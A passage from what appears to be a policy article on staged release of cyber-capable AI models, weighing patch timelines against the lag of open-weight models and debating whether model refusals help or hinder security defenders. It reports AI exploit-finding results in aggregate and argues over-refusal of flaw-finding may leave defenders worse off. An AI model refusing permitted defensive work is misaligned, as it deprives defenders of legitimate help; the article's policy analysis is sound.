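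This comparison leaves out the time Anthropic needs to find the flaw and have somebody check it, because the 135 days start with the report. It also leaves out the time users take to install the update. On the other hand, many maintainers fix a flaw long before the limit, and Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before its announcement. The table shows how much these factors matter. Its numbers are invented, apart from the 135 days and AISI's two estimates.

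| Situation | Users protected after | If the gap is 4 months | If the gap is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix takes 30 days, installation 14 | 44 days | 78 days early | 169 days early |
| Fix takes 135 days, everyone installs it at once | 135 days | 13 days late | 78 days early |
| Finding and checking take 30 days, fix 135, installation 30 | 195 days | 73 days late | 18 days early |

A fast maintainer is early under both estimates, and in the slowest case the result depends on which estimate is right. But even an early patch leaves users at risk until they install it. An attacker who waits for the patch can use it as a guide to the flaw, and may then need only hours to write an exploit. The 30 days of installation in the last row are therefore dangerous whenever they fall.

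Attacks may begin some time after an equivalent open-weight model is released, because attackers still have to obtain enough computing power, build tools around the model and choose targets. Attackers may also have acted earlier with weaker models, as the spies and criminals in Anthropic's reports did.

### Is the delay worth having?

Critics can reasonably conclude that refusals hinder defenders for little benefit. Open-weight models are cheap and a few months behind closed models, a gap that was shrinking in AISI's tests, and maintainers have fixed only a small share of the reported flaws. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

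However, these researchers can download the same open-weight models as the attackers. Refusals deprive them of the better closed model's help, which is a real loss, especially during an emergency, but that alone does not put them behind an attacker who is also limited to open-weight models. They are at a disadvantage if they lack the money or skill to run an open-weight model, if their employer forbids it, or if the attacker has found a way to use a closed model.

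The argument for staged release depends on the opposite conclusion, that a few months matter if defenders fix the most important software first. The best support for this is how much models improve in that time. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber developed 24 exploits, while its successor found 948 different flaws for the same kind of exploit. The successor's run was in October, about four months after the full release of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. The conditions may have differed, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested with the same system as the newest model, exploited 166 flaws. An attacker whose model is one or two generations behind may therefore have far fewer ways into an up-to-date Linux machine.

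The low overall repair rate could be less worrying if defenders fix the right flaws first. Attackers may care most about a few hundred flaws in browsers, operating systems and widely used servers, in which case thousands of unfixed minor flaws matter little. But defenders have to know which flaws to prioritize. Claude and the maintainers often disagreed about severity, and Mythos Preview exploited at least one Windows flaw that Microsoft had considered a less likely target. Nobody has published repair rates weighted by how many people use the software, which would show whether the important flaws are fixed first.

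The evidence favours refusing to write new exploits for unvetted users, because exploit writing is where the strongest models are furthest ahead of those attackers can get elsewhere. The case for refusing to find flaws is weaker, because older models already find many of them, other people often find the same ones within days, and refusing to help defenders may leave flaws open until attackers' models find them.

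If open-weight models stay about five months behind, attackers will get each new generation of stronger tools about five months late. Defenders benefit from this delay only if they fix the flaws each new model can find before a comparable open-weight model is released. Old machines that nobody updates don't benefit. For those machines, OpenAI's researchers recommend assuming that a well-resourced attacker with access to any ordinary user account can take full control.
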